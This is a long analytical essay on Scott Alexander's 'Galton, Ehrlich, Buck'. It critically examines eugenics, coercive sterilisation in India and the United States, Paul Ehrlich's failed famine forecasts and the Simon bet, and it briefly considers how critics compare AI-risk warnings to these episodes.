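# Eugenics, Paul Ehrlich's overpopulation forecasts and AI risk: the debate over the Astral Codex Ten essay "Galton, Ehrlich, Buck"

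## What the essay argues

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is an essay on eugenics, overpopulation and forced sterilisation by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It appeared on 15 May 2023. Scene Wiki's *Francis Galton*, an index of the blog, gives that date for the latest post to mention Galton.

The essay is named after three people. Francis Galton (1822–1911) was an English scientist who discovered correlation and regression to the mean. He also coined the word "eugenics" for the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of mass famine and called for population control. He died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Carrie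 Buck was a young Virginian who challenged her state's sterilisation law before the Supreme Court in 1927 and lost.

Alexander asks why one of two similar causes became unmentionable while the other kept its good name. He does not mention artificial intelligence or try to measure how often experts are right. Others have applied the two histories to those subjects. When researchers warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, sceptics can point to eugenicists and population forecasters as earlier eminent people who raised an alarm and were wrong.

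Three terms describe this kind of reasoning. A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the present one. A base rate is how often something happened in that class. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, without considering its own details. Of the three, only "Outside View" appears in the essay, where one character uses it as a reproach.

### The dialogue

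The psychologist Adam Mastroianni reviewed Galton's autobiography on his blog Experimental History, under the title *How to keep cakes moist and cause the greatest tragedies of the 20th century*. He wondered why a man so ahead of his time in statistics and meteorology could not see beyond it in morality. Alexander presented the argument about eugenics that followed as a dialogue between two invented characters, Beroe and Adraste.

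Beroe, who speaks first, sees nothing wrong with eugenics without compulsion, such as paying talented people who have children, sperm banks with gifted donors, and free contraception for anyone who wants it. She argues that Islam inspired Osama bin Laden, but we still think it is fine to practise Islam without murder.

Adraste answers by pointing out that the United States sterilised between 60,000 and 150,000 people. In *Buck v. Bell* the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that involuntary sterilisation was constitutional, and Virginia sterilised Buck for a supposed mental disability. Adraste says that a relative had probably raped Buck and that the family wanted no more inconvenient pregnancies. The authorities then sterilised Buck's sister as well, on the theory that she must carry the same genes. Adraste says Galton had asked for something voluntary and scientifically careful,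 as Beroe does now, but his listeners nodded and did something coercive and horrifying. She argues that some slopes really are slippery, and she would rather people did not think about eugenics at all.

Beroe objects that this rule would rule out too much. By the same reasoning, she says, we should ban Islam, because bad people have used it to promote bad things. Adraste replies that we have to weigh harms and benefits, and that keeping the taboo on eugenics does little harm. Beroe answers that nobody can weigh the benefits of an idea while refusing to hear it discussed. She adds that any good thing would be bad if a dictator imposed it violently, and she suspects that people will remember this only when they already dislike the idea. Adraste responds that if eugenics is not tempting, there is no reason to do it, and if it is very tempting, someone will go too far. In a footnote, Alexander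 says he does not think anyone can defend the claim that eugenics would fail to work, so Adraste's case has to rest on moral grounds alone. Adraste ends by saying that she would probably also oppose another idea with a record like that of eugenics if the same sort of smug Western elites promoted it.

Here Alexander says in his own voice that she would lose. His counterexample is Ehrlich, who wrote that the United States should have volunteered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments to help India sterilise all men with three or more children. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," Ehrlich wrote. The sterilisations took place, but the famines he forecast for the 1970s did not come on anything like the scale he predicted.

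Alexander's account of events in India relies on Prajakta Gupte's *India, the Emergency, and the Politics of Mass Sterilization*, an article for the Association for Asian Studies. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 that lasted twenty-one months. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no office, gave every state's chief minister a sterilisation quota. Officials withheld pay and promotion from public employees until they had been sterilised or had brought in enough other people for the operation. Drivers needed a sterilisation certificate to renew their licences, and hospitals suspended free treatment for patients who could not show one. Police took poor men from railway stations and bus stops, regardless of age or marital status. Officials also made irrigation water, electricity and ration cards conditional on sterilisation, according to the historian Matthew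 Connelly, quoted in a 2008 Econlib post.

Alexander estimates that about eight million people were sterilised over two years and guesses that well under half of them were willing. The pace was faster than his two-year figure suggests. Gupte gives annual totals of 1.3 million for 1975, 2.6 million for 1976 and 8.1 million for 1977. Since the campaign collapsed after the election of March 1977, the last figure must cover the twelve months up to that election. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, write that the programme began in April 1976 and lasted ten months. Aiyar (2025), in *The Emergency and politics of the body*, reports that India recorded more than 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the decade before.

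None of this hurt Ehrlich's standing. He received a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize in 1990, and the Royal Society made him a fellow in 2012. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* praises him as a pioneer in alerting the public to overpopulation. By contrast, University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020. Alexander concludes that people do not much mind coercive sterilisation unless somebody calls it eugenics.

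Later events have mostly supported him. On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary, and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complained that it did not mention his advocacy of sterilisation. One exception to this silence is the geographer Danny Dorling, who wrote in his *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies.

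When the dialogue resumes, Beroe argues that if forced sterilisation discredits eugenics, it should discredit environmentalism ten times as much, since people acting in the name of the environment sterilised ten times as many. Adraste finds this absurd, because anyone can tell the difference between saving the whales and sterilising Indians. Beroe replies that anyone can also tell a sperm bank from a forced operation, and that Adraste refused to allow her that distinction. Adraste asks her to drop her "pathological extreme Outside View" and look at each movement as a whole, including its other successes and failures. Beroe distrusts appeals to context because people use them to smuggle in their prejudices. She would rather accept that both movements contain good and evil ideas and judge each idea separately.

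If somebody proposes giving all power to a nice-seeming communist, Adraste wants to be able to object that this has gone badly before. Beroe concedes this. She says past atrocities cast "deontological shadows" (deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do), and people are right to be wary of acting anywhere near them. But she thinks an atrocity should rarely cast a shadow over speech, belief or opinion, because a society that bans those loses its means of correcting itself.

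This is the one paragraph that Alexander says he agrees with, and it is narrower than the dialogue around it. A reader can accept it and still reject every eugenic policy. In practice, it protects discussion, including discussion of heredity and intelligence. Alexander has critics on those subjects, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who has published a critical overview of Alexander's engagement with "human biodiversity", known to Thorstad's readers as a modern form of race science.

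### Coria's footnote

In a footnote to that paragraph, a third character, Coria, claims that Ehrlich did nothing wrong "in expectation". Coria argues that Ehrlich had good reason to believe population growth was about to end the world, because he was extending the trends of his day. The Green Revolution averted disaster by raising crop yields from the 1960s on with new wheat and rice varieties, fertiliser and irrigation, but Coria says that most forecasters did not consider it possible. Had Ehrlich been right, Coria argues, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to save the world.

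Coria also argues that Ehrlich did not act alone on his belief. He put his case to governments, which is how societies decide whether to break a moral rule in the public interest. Governments seize property and confine whole populations during an epidemic, and we do not call it theft or kidnapping. The court in *Buck* reasoned the same way when it held that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Coria judges individuals by strict moral rules and governments partly by results, so she can call the sterilisation campaigns bad without calling Ehrlich wicked. She compares him to a man who hugs a friend and sets off an aneurysm that neither of them knew about. She excuses Galton's followers on the same grounds, and concludes that anyone who hopes to do better than Ehrlich will have to be smarter rather than more moral.

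In her last paragraph, Coria invites opponents of sterilisation to lobby against it as citizens, on equal terms with its supporters, and to accept that whoever turns out to be wrong lacked intelligence, not virtue. Alexander says he disagrees with this paragraph but admits that the problem bothers him, because he finds it hard to find a position between Coria's and a libertarianism that allows the state to do almost nothing.

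I think this footnote, more than the dialogue, makes the essay relevant to AI, because Coria recasts a moral failure as a forecasting failure.

If Coria is right, everything depends on whether the people who raise an alarm can tell a real danger from an imagined one. But her analogy is weak, because nobody expects a hug to hurt, while anyone who proposes to sterilise millions of people by force knows beforehand that the harm is certain and the benefit rests on a forecast. How much someone should check before proposing that is a moral question as well as an intellectual one, and Coria doesn't address it. She also assumes that a true forecast of famine would have made compulsion necessary.

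### Did Galton oppose compulsion?

Adraste's argument depends on Galton having supported only voluntary eugenics and his followers having betrayed him. Alexander writes that the forced sterilisations came "without his support or consent", but he qualifies this in a footnote. He says there that most of Galton's speeches were about positive eugenics, which encourages some people to have children, rather than negative eugenics, which prevents others from having them. He also mentions an unpublished novel by Galton in which a eugenic state uses social pressure and sometimes exile, and adds that he is no expert.

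In "Race Improvement", the last chapter of *Memories of my Life* (1908), the autobiography that Mastroianni reviewed, Galton complains that critics wrongly accuse him of wanting compulsory marriages. But he does think that "stern compulsion ought to be exerted" to stop people with serious lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality or pauperism from having children freely. He suggests "seclusion", or other means yet to be devised that a humane and well-informed public could accept. A few pages later, he lists checking the birth-rate of the "Unfit" as the first aim of eugenics and encouraging the "Fit" as the second.

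The novel is also harsher than Alexander's footnote suggests. In Kantsaywhere, the eugenic state Galton imagined, officials forbid people with low marks to have children. Mastroianni quotes the penalties for those who stay and disobey, which range from fines and boycott to deportation and "life-long segregation".

Galton does not propose sterilisation in either work, and he could be cautious about evidence. In *Essays in Eugenics* he discusses locking up habitual criminals for long periods, partly to keep them from having children, and says that inquiries will have to measure how important that purpose is. So Alexander is right that Galton wanted more research, but wrong if he means that Galton wanted eugenics to be voluntary. Adraste worries that eugenics slid into coercion. Its founder already accepted some coercion, so the slide was shorter than she thinks and her suspicion of the idea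 is more reasonable. This does not refute Beroe, whose own proposals contain no compulsion, but she can no longer argue that eugenics was harmless until later people spoiled it.

### How much of India's campaign was Ehrlich's?

In his sharpest comparison, Alexander writes that Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilisations without Galton's consent, while Ehrlich's led to several million with Ehrlich's. The claim about Ehrlich has a problem with dates.

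India began a national family planning programme in 1951, seventeen years before *The Population Bomb*. Kulkarni (2016), in *Fading out of Neo-Malthusianism in India*, calls it the world's first government programme of its kind and describes strong support in government and civil society, with only feeble dissent. In *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, the historian Gyan Prakash describes a Congress party planning committee, chaired by Jawaharlal Nehru, that was already worried in 1940 about the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata".

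American pressure also came before the book. Lyndon Johnson, whom Alexander lists among Ehrlich's supporters, withheld food aid in 1965 until India agreed to offer incentives for sterilisation, according to Gupte. Prakash is more cautious about what Johnson and Indira Gandhi said to each other, since no record of their talks survives, but he has no doubt that the Americans used aid as leverage. In 1966 the Indian government introduced payments for sterilisation and for the insertion of contraceptive devices. In Bihar, where there was a famine, 100,000 people came forward that year and 200,000 the next.

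Ehrlich wanted to supply helicopters for a plan to sterilise Indian fathers of three or more children, but the plan was not his. In the passage as Alexander prints it, "we" suggested the plan. Prakash credits a similar proposal to Sripati Chandrasekhar, a demographer who became India's health minister in 1967 and wanted compulsory sterilisation for every man with more than three children. The cabinet turned him down. Prakash mentions Ehrlich once, as the writer who set an "anxious tone".

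Foundations and lenders had much more to do with it. The Ford Foundation placed consultants inside the Indian health ministry, and in 1965 a visiting population expert reported hearing from several Indians that the "government does whatever the Ford Foundation says it should do" on family planning. An interim Ford report in 1970 speculated about compulsory sterilisation. Ford's influence seems to have come more from access than from money. Its board approved $5 million at about the time that India's plan for 1961–66 set aside 270 million rupees, more than ten times as much at the exchange rate then. These figures are hard to reconcile with Alexander's remark that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations provided much of the funding, but they predate the Emergency, which is the period he is writing about.

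He also says that the World Bank made its support in 1975 conditional on more sterilisations. Gupte reports a Bank loan of $66 million for sterilisation between 1972 and 1980, and general Western pressure, but no such condition. The Bank did encourage the Indian programme. Its president, Robert McNamara, reviewed the programme and "essentially cheered Sanjay on", according to *Birth Control*, The New York Sun's review of Connelly's book on the movement.

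Outside pressure had existed for a decade, however, and the number of operations tripled only in 1976. Gupte attributes the increase to Sanjay Gandhi, who wanted control of the Congress party and a large national problem that he could be seen to solve quickly. She judges that the political motive for compulsion was much stronger than the demographic one. Prakash would put more weight on earlier practices, since mobile vasectomy camps, targets and payments to the destitute were all in use by the early 1970s. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Indian officials and foreign advisers built the sterilization program over twenty years, and the Emergency removed the restraints on it.

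Ehrlich's part in this was to endorse coercion in print to an enormous audience, which is a serious charge by itself. But the statements Alexander quotes date from 1968 and 2015, and neither is about the 1976 campaign. The claim that his ideas led to several million operations therefore fails, while Alexander's complaint about reputations stands, because it requires only that Ehrlich advocated forced sterilisation and that hardly anyone held it against him.

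Coria's defence, that Ehrlich put his case to the government and the government agreed, is weaker. He was an American urging his own government to press a foreign one, and the people who would undergo the surgery had no vote in Washington. Connelly (2006) argues in *Seeing beyond the State* that this was typical. Activists and scientists outside government were usually the first and most persistent advocates of population control, and they worked through a network of public and private agencies "without having to answer to anyone in particular". President Eisenhower despaired over population growth in private meetings in 1958 and 1959, but then told a reporter he could not imagine a less proper subject for government.

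Coria allows governments to act for the greater good only within their constitutions and after due consideration. Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to give itself power over family planning while it held thousands of opposition leaders in jail and censored the press. *Buck v. Bell* is the better test of Coria's rule, because the procedure worked as designed and still led to the wrong result when a state passed a sterilization law and the Supreme Court upheld it.

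India's experience also supports Beroe's closing paragraph better than anything she says herself. Health ministry officials knew that Sanjay Gandhi's timetable was impossible, but none of them dared to tell him. When police fired on villagers who resisted, killing thirteen people in one place and twenty-five in another, newspapers could seldom report it, and Gandhi dismissed the figures for forced operations as fabrications. Then his mother lifted the Emergency and called an election. Her party lost heavily in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, where officials had used the most force, and gained in Tamil Nadu and Kerala, where they had not. Gupte reports that doctors performed a tenth as many sterilisations in the year after the vote as in the year before.

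## How far experts backed the two causes, and what they got wrong

Many experts backed both eugenics and the campaign against overpopulation, as people assume when they cite the two as reasons to distrust expert warnings. But the specialists closest to each subject disagreed more than the public could tell, because the doubters mostly voiced their doubts at their own meetings and in their own journals.

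### Geneticists and eugenics

Eugenics was well established in universities. According to a widely repeated count, 376 American college courses covered it by 1928. Harvard University Press issued *Genetics and Eugenics* (1916), a textbook by the Harvard zoologist William Castle, five times in under five years. In Britain the Eugenics Education Society, a campaigning body, had more than 1,000 members by 1914, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026). R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, wrote several of his early papers in its offices while drawing a salary from it. The first two presidents of the Genetical Society, the geneticists' learned body, both had ties to the eugenics society.

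Course lists and memberships show reach, which is not the same as agreement, and Aylward and colleagues describe early geneticists as "far from unanimous". Some of the apparent dissent was mild, though. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, refused to join the eugenicists and warned them in 1921 that alliances between pure and applied science were dangerous. He was protecting his science. As Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, points out, Bateson thought the state could justifiably stop the "feeble-minded" from having children, and in 1914 he called them "social vermin". ("Feeble-minded" was a loose label of the period for people whom doctors or officials judged to be of low intelligence.)

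J. B. S. Haldane said that science justified American eugenics about as much as the gospels justified the Inquisition, but he still hoped that science would one day guide human evolution. The American geneticist T. H. Morgan complained in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925) that the published family pedigrees could make human heredity seem to consist mainly of defects. Lancelot Hogben and Lionel Penrose went furthest in their criticism. Hogben attacked the eugenics movement's science in a 1931 book, and Penrose's survey of 1,280 patients, published in 1938, traced mental disability to a wide mixture of genetic and environmental causes.

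By then the policy was law in much of the United States, where geneticists' testimony had helped Virginia win *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. In Britain, Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

Even the opponents were reluctant to speak out as a profession. In 1934 a rabbit breeder named Richardson, angry at Nazi claims about percentages of Jewish "blood", asked the Genetical Society to let its committee comment publicly on heredity. Haldane, the society's president, loathed the Nazis but feared a split. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

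### The arithmetic of a recessive gene

In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander calls Galton's successors "utterly and inexcusably confused" for treating every bad trait as a simple recessive gene that sterilisation could remove. Some were, including the American psychologist Henry Goddard, who made this claim about feeble-mindedness using family histories in which later researchers found embellishment and fabrication. But by 1917 geneticists had worked out that sterilisation would work slowly even if Goddard were right.

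A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Let q be the gene's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies at that place in the genome. If people pair off at random, a fraction q² of them have the trait and a further 2q(1 − q) are carriers, with one copy and no symptoms. Now suppose that no affected person has children. Carriers still pass the gene on, and its frequency in the next generation is q/(1 + q). After n generations it is

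q_n = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀)

where q₀ is the starting frequency. If 1 person in 100 has the trait, q₀ is 0.1. Cutting the rate to 1 in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, or some six centuries. Cutting it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 306. Progress slows because the gene increasingly sits where the policy cannot reach it: at 1 in 100 there are 18 carriers for every affected person, and at 1 in 100,000 there are about 630.

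Reginald Punnett, the Cambridge professor of genetics, published a version of this calculation in 1917 after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He estimated that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded and found that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years. (The formula gives 298 generations.) Critics of eugenics used the figure to argue against it. But Punnett, a committed eugenicist, concluded that the authorities would also have to find and restrict the carriers, who by his numbers made up a tenth of the population.

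Fisher answered Punnett in 1924, calculating that sterilisation would cut the number of cases by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. Their results did not really conflict. The formula gives both of Fisher's figures if the trait starts at 1 in 100, while at Punnett's 3 in 1,000 the reductions would be 10 and 26 per cent. Selection against a recessive gene works best at the start, when the trait is common, so advocates could cite the large drop over the first three generations, while opponents could cite the slow decline over the next three hundred. The eugenicists printed thousands of copies of Fisher's article.

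Fisher also did not think that one gene explained all feeble-mindedness. He wrote that "no responsible authority would claim that all feeble-minded cases are genetically alike", and he used the complications to argue for sterilisation. He argued that people with the condition tended to marry within the same social class, which would concentrate the genes and speed up their removal. Alexander's word "confused" describes Goddard much better than it describes Fisher.

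Most of the traits that eugenicists cared about depend on many genes and on upbringing, and for those even the recessive formula overstates how much sterilisation would achieve. If a trait follows a bell curve and owes half its variation to genes, sterilising the lowest 1 per cent would reduce the share of people below the old cut-off by roughly 7 per cent in the next generation, compared with 17 per cent for a simple recessive trait. Penrose argued that a slightly better environment could outweigh any such effect within a generation.

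The eugenicists' worst scientific mistake came before the arithmetic. They mistook a social judgment about poor and badly schooled people for a biological condition, and accepted weak data that seemed to confirm it. Better genetics alone did not correct this, since Fisher used it to defend sterilisation and Penrose used Fisher's own methods to argue against sterilisation.

### Biologists against demographers

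Punnett took his figure of 3 in 1,000 from Edward East, a Harvard geneticist whose 1923 book warned that the world would run out of food. East is part of the history of environmental Malthusianism, the belief that population growth is the main cause of environmental damage. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. In her history of the belief, *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, Merchant (2022) says that biologists spread it and demographers mostly doubted it.

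The split began in the 1920s, when both sides agreed that American population growth was slowing but disagreed about what it meant. East and the biologist Raymond Pearl concluded that the country was nearing its natural limit, while the insurance statisticians Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka feared that it would soon have too few people. During the Depression, the government paid farmers to leave land idle. Pearl abandoned his theory, and the statisticians' methods became the basis of demography.

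After 1945, death rates in poor countries were falling before those countries industrialized, and demographers feared that population would outgrow the economy. A 1958 study by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover calculated that halving India's birth rate would raise income per head by 40 per cent over thirty years. Merchant notes that the study's starting assumptions entirely determined this result, but governments took it as proof.

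Demographers disputed the environmental case, especially once Ehrlich and others applied it to the United States. In his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional society, Coale argued that the country should not campaign for fewer births. He complained that people had begun to blame population growth for "almost every national failure or shortcoming", and pointed out that half as many Americans could still poison the air and water if nobody stopped them. He did not attack Ehrlich by name. At the association's 1970 meeting, Frank Notestein, Coale's former teacher, argued that pollution had grown much faster than population and that population control distracted from dealing with it.

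Kingsley Davis took the other side. In 1967 he argued in *Science* that voluntary family planning would work too slowly, and he became the only prominent demographer on the board of Zero Population Growth, the campaign group that Ehrlich led.

Little of this reached newspaper readers. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, explain that public fear of overpopulation won support for the demographers' own programmes, so they had reason not to challenge it. But an internal memorandum at the Population Council, which financed much of American demography, called Zero Population Growth "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Ehrlich told a colleague in 1969 that the council's leaders hated his guts.

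Merchant concludes that scientists never reached a consensus on population and the environment. Her evidence is strong on pollution in rich countries but much weaker on hunger in poor ones, because the objections she quotes from Coale and Notestein are about American rivers and cities and don't address the famine forecast. Demographers also wanted lower birth rates in Asia and advised programmes there to reduce them. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* (2004) lists most demographers among those who accepted Malthus's view.

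In 1968, both camps would have told a government that rapid population growth in poor countries was dangerous and that contraception would help, but they would not have agreed on compulsion. Looking back in 1988, Coale said that force was more likely to "bring down the government than the birth rate", as Indira Gandhi had found.

In a survey of European demographers reported in *Population and Climate Change* (van Dalen and Henkens, 2021), 31 per cent agreed that the world's population exceeds what the Earth can support and 45 per cent disagreed.

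### Ehrlich's forecasts and the harvests

*The Population Bomb* opened by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In a 1970 magazine interview, Ehrlich raised the figure to between 100 and 200 million deaths a year over the next decade. Fewer than 60 million people a year were then dying of all causes, so he was predicting that annual deaths worldwide would more than double.

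Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and the Sahel killed a few million people in the 1970s. Between 1968 and 1980 the world's population grew by about a quarter and its cereal harvest by about a third. Famines with at least 100,000 deaths killed about 30 million people in total in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths came from Mao's Great Leap Forward, a political disaster that ended before Ehrlich made his forecasts, so the comparison overstates what better farming achieved.

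Ehrlich had assumed that births and harvests would go on much as they had. An older forecast shows how well this method can seem to work. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it rose to infinity on 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. As late as 1990 the true population was slightly above the curve. By 2020 the curve predicted about 27 billion people, but the world had fewer than 8 billion.

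The trend ended because fertility fell, from an average of about five children per woman in the late 1960s to fewer than two and a half now. Demographers had expected such a fall because of the theory of the demographic transition, which holds that as countries modernise, death rates drop first and birth rates follow. But they worried that poor countries would get stuck halfway, with low death rates and high birth rates.

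Ehrlich's error about harvests is harder to judge. Coria excuses him because most forecasters thought the Green Revolution impossible, but it had begun by 1968. The Ehrlichs wrote *The Population Bomb* after visiting Delhi in 1966, between two failed monsoons. That year India imported thousands of tonnes of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico. On 8 March 1968 William Gaud, who ran the American foreign aid agency, gave the Green Revolution its name in a speech about record harvests in Asia. The book came out in May. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and for the 1971 edition Ehrlich removed a remark that he could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980.

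Nobody in 1968 could be sure that the gains would last. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, warned when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that it had only given the world some time. A careful forecaster could reasonably have feared a great famine. Ehrlich was certain of one, so he proposed that the United States cut off food aid to countries he considered "beyond hope", including India and Egypt. Coria's defence justifies the fear but not this proposal, which might have helped to cause the famine Ehrlich predicted if the United States had adopted it.

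### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought people like Ehrlich left human ingenuity out of their forecasts. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or switch to something else. In 1980 he offered to bet on resource prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

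Simon had some luck. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, and the price of tin collapsed in 1985 when an international agreement supporting it failed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later replayed the bet over ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. The bet is therefore weak evidence about whether resources are running out. It covered only metal prices, so it is no evidence about famine, and Ehrlich's famine forecasts would have failed just as badly if he had won.

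### Ehrlich's defence and his obituaries

Ehrlich never conceded much. He said that he had offered scenarios, not predictions, but only three imagined futures in *The Population Bomb* fit that description, and the book opens with predictions. In 2009 he and his wife and co-author, Anne, judged that the book's worst flaw was too much optimism. In 2015 he said that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic".

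His admirers made a similar case after he died. *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, a page kept by MAHB, an environmental network he founded, links to an essay entitled "Paul Ehrlich was early, not wrong" and to another that credits him with being right about a growing human enterprise on a finite planet, if not about every date. The planet's limits may yet matter a great deal, but a warning with no date can never turn out false. Only a forecast with dates could have justified giving up on India in 1968, and his dated forecast failed.

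The institutions that honoured Ehrlich have said little about his failed forecasts or the coercion. The obituary from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences lists his prizes at length but covers *The Population Bomb* in one sentence, which says he advocated population control and mentions neither. The tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gave the book one paragraph. According to Demsas, it put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and mentioned his interest in human population only halfway through, as an extension of his work on butterflies. She objected that the journal should have engaged with his errors, since events had by then tested his forecasts.

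Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, which *Nature* published a week after Ehrlich's death, was harsher. It says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. It claims more influence in India than the dates support. From the right, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) called Ehrlich a eugenicist and an authoritarian.

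Alexander was exaggerating when he wrote in 2023 that "no one cares" about Ehrlich's support for forced sterilisation. In 2026 the remark is plainly untrue of journalists and at least one leading scientific journal, but it is still nearly true of Stanford and the National Academy, whose long remembrances of him don't mention forced sterilisation.

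## How the lesson was applied to AI risk

Few of the people who responded to Alexander's essay discussed AI. Most of the writers who compare AI warnings with the population scare made the comparison independently, and one of them, Archie McKenzie, published about six weeks before the essay appeared.

### Replies to the essay

Joel McGuire came closest to connecting the two in *What's the track record of secular eschatology?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the most serious dangers. Eschatology is doctrine about the end of the world.) The dialogue made McGuire wonder how well reasonable people had predicted catastrophes, so he listed the cases he could think of.

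He started with overpopulation and the old fear that average intelligence would fall because clever people had fewer children. He added the depletion of water, fertiliser and oil, ecological collapse and, with three question marks, nanotechnology. He wasn't sure whether to count the communist prediction that capitalism would collapse. He tentatively included global warming because he thought people worried too little when action would have achieved the most, and may worry too much now that solar power is so cheap.

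McGuire mentioned AI only once in the post, when he remarked that effective altruists considered several of these fears overblown compared with AI and engineered pathogens. But his tentative conclusion also applies to AI. He leaned towards thinking that past fears were exaggerated because they "consistently discount the likelihood that someone will fix the problem" in a way nobody could yet imagine. He asked readers for cases where the worry had been justified, and he recognized that his main example was uncertain, because if nobody but Norman Borlaug would have bred the new wheat, the world was lucky in the 1970s and Ehrlich was less wrong than he looks.

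McGuire then imagined sending an ideal effective altruist back in time with no memory of how things turned out. He asked how confident effective altruists should be now if that person would have made the same mistakes as everyone else. The 1960s suggest a partial answer. Someone in 1968 who was unsure whether Ehrlich was right could still have funded crop research and voluntary contraception, which would have done good whether or not the famine came. Forced sterilisation and an end to food aid made sense, if they ever did, only to someone who was sure the famine was coming.

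In the comments under the essay, one reader also raised AI as a reason to lose interest in eugenics, arguing that human genetics changes too slowly to matter with human-level AI on the horizon. Another granted that this might be so but concluded that genetic research was still worth pursuing, because such AI was probably a long way off. This reader cited an old remark by the economist Robin Hanson about 5 per cent progress per decade. The first reader's guess looks better now, but neither reader asked whether AI researchers might be repeating Ehrlich's mistake.

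### Forecasts that failed

Writers who do ask that tend to conclude both that dire forecasts usually fail and that people who believe them come to support extreme measures. Neither conclusion implies the other. People can support monstrous measures because of a forecast that turns out to be right, and a wrong forecast may only lead them to do something harmless, such as saving water.

Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial of 11 September, opens with the first lesson in its shortest form. The editors quote Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, on AI killing everyone by the end of the decade; Greta Thunberg on climate change; and Ehrlich on starvation. They write that they would worry about AI if they had not heard countless such predictions before.

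Of the three, only Ehrlich made a forecast that can already be checked. Thunberg's sentence, as the editors quote it, sets a five-year deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for extinction. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, so he was reporting what they thought possible. The editors also cite President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. They reply that American reserves have since grown by 28 per cent, but Carter was talking about world reserves.

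James A. Lewis gives a longer list of failed predictions in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including the population bomb, peak oil and an "age of famine" that the New Republic announced in 1964. He also cites a pundit who forecast in 2019 that a pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. This example weakens his argument, because a government that had listened to the forecast would have been better prepared a year later, even though the predicted death toll was wrong. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks could have destroyed whole societies.

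Most of his commentary explains why people believe in catastrophes. He blames the memory of the bomb, lost faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. He says the question is not whether the warnings about AI are right, "since they are not". His account may be correct, but it would explain belief in a true warning equally well.

McKenzie at least argues about the technology. In Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), he compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects that superhuman AI would kill everyone. McKenzie opens with "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and lets the reader assume the line is Yudkowsky's before revealing that it is Ehrlich's. He argues that both men are fatalistic and associate with academics.

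Yudkowsky had compared a fight against a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a strong chess program. McKenzie replied that chess is a bad model for the world because it has fixed rules and a computer can improve by playing itself millions of times. He added that intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and that nobody was anywhere close to building such a system. A reader answered that the simplicity of chess explains why machines mastered it decades ago, but doesn't show that they could never master anything messier. The reader added that a computer, unlike a human brain, doesn't have to fit through the birth canal or run on 20 watts.

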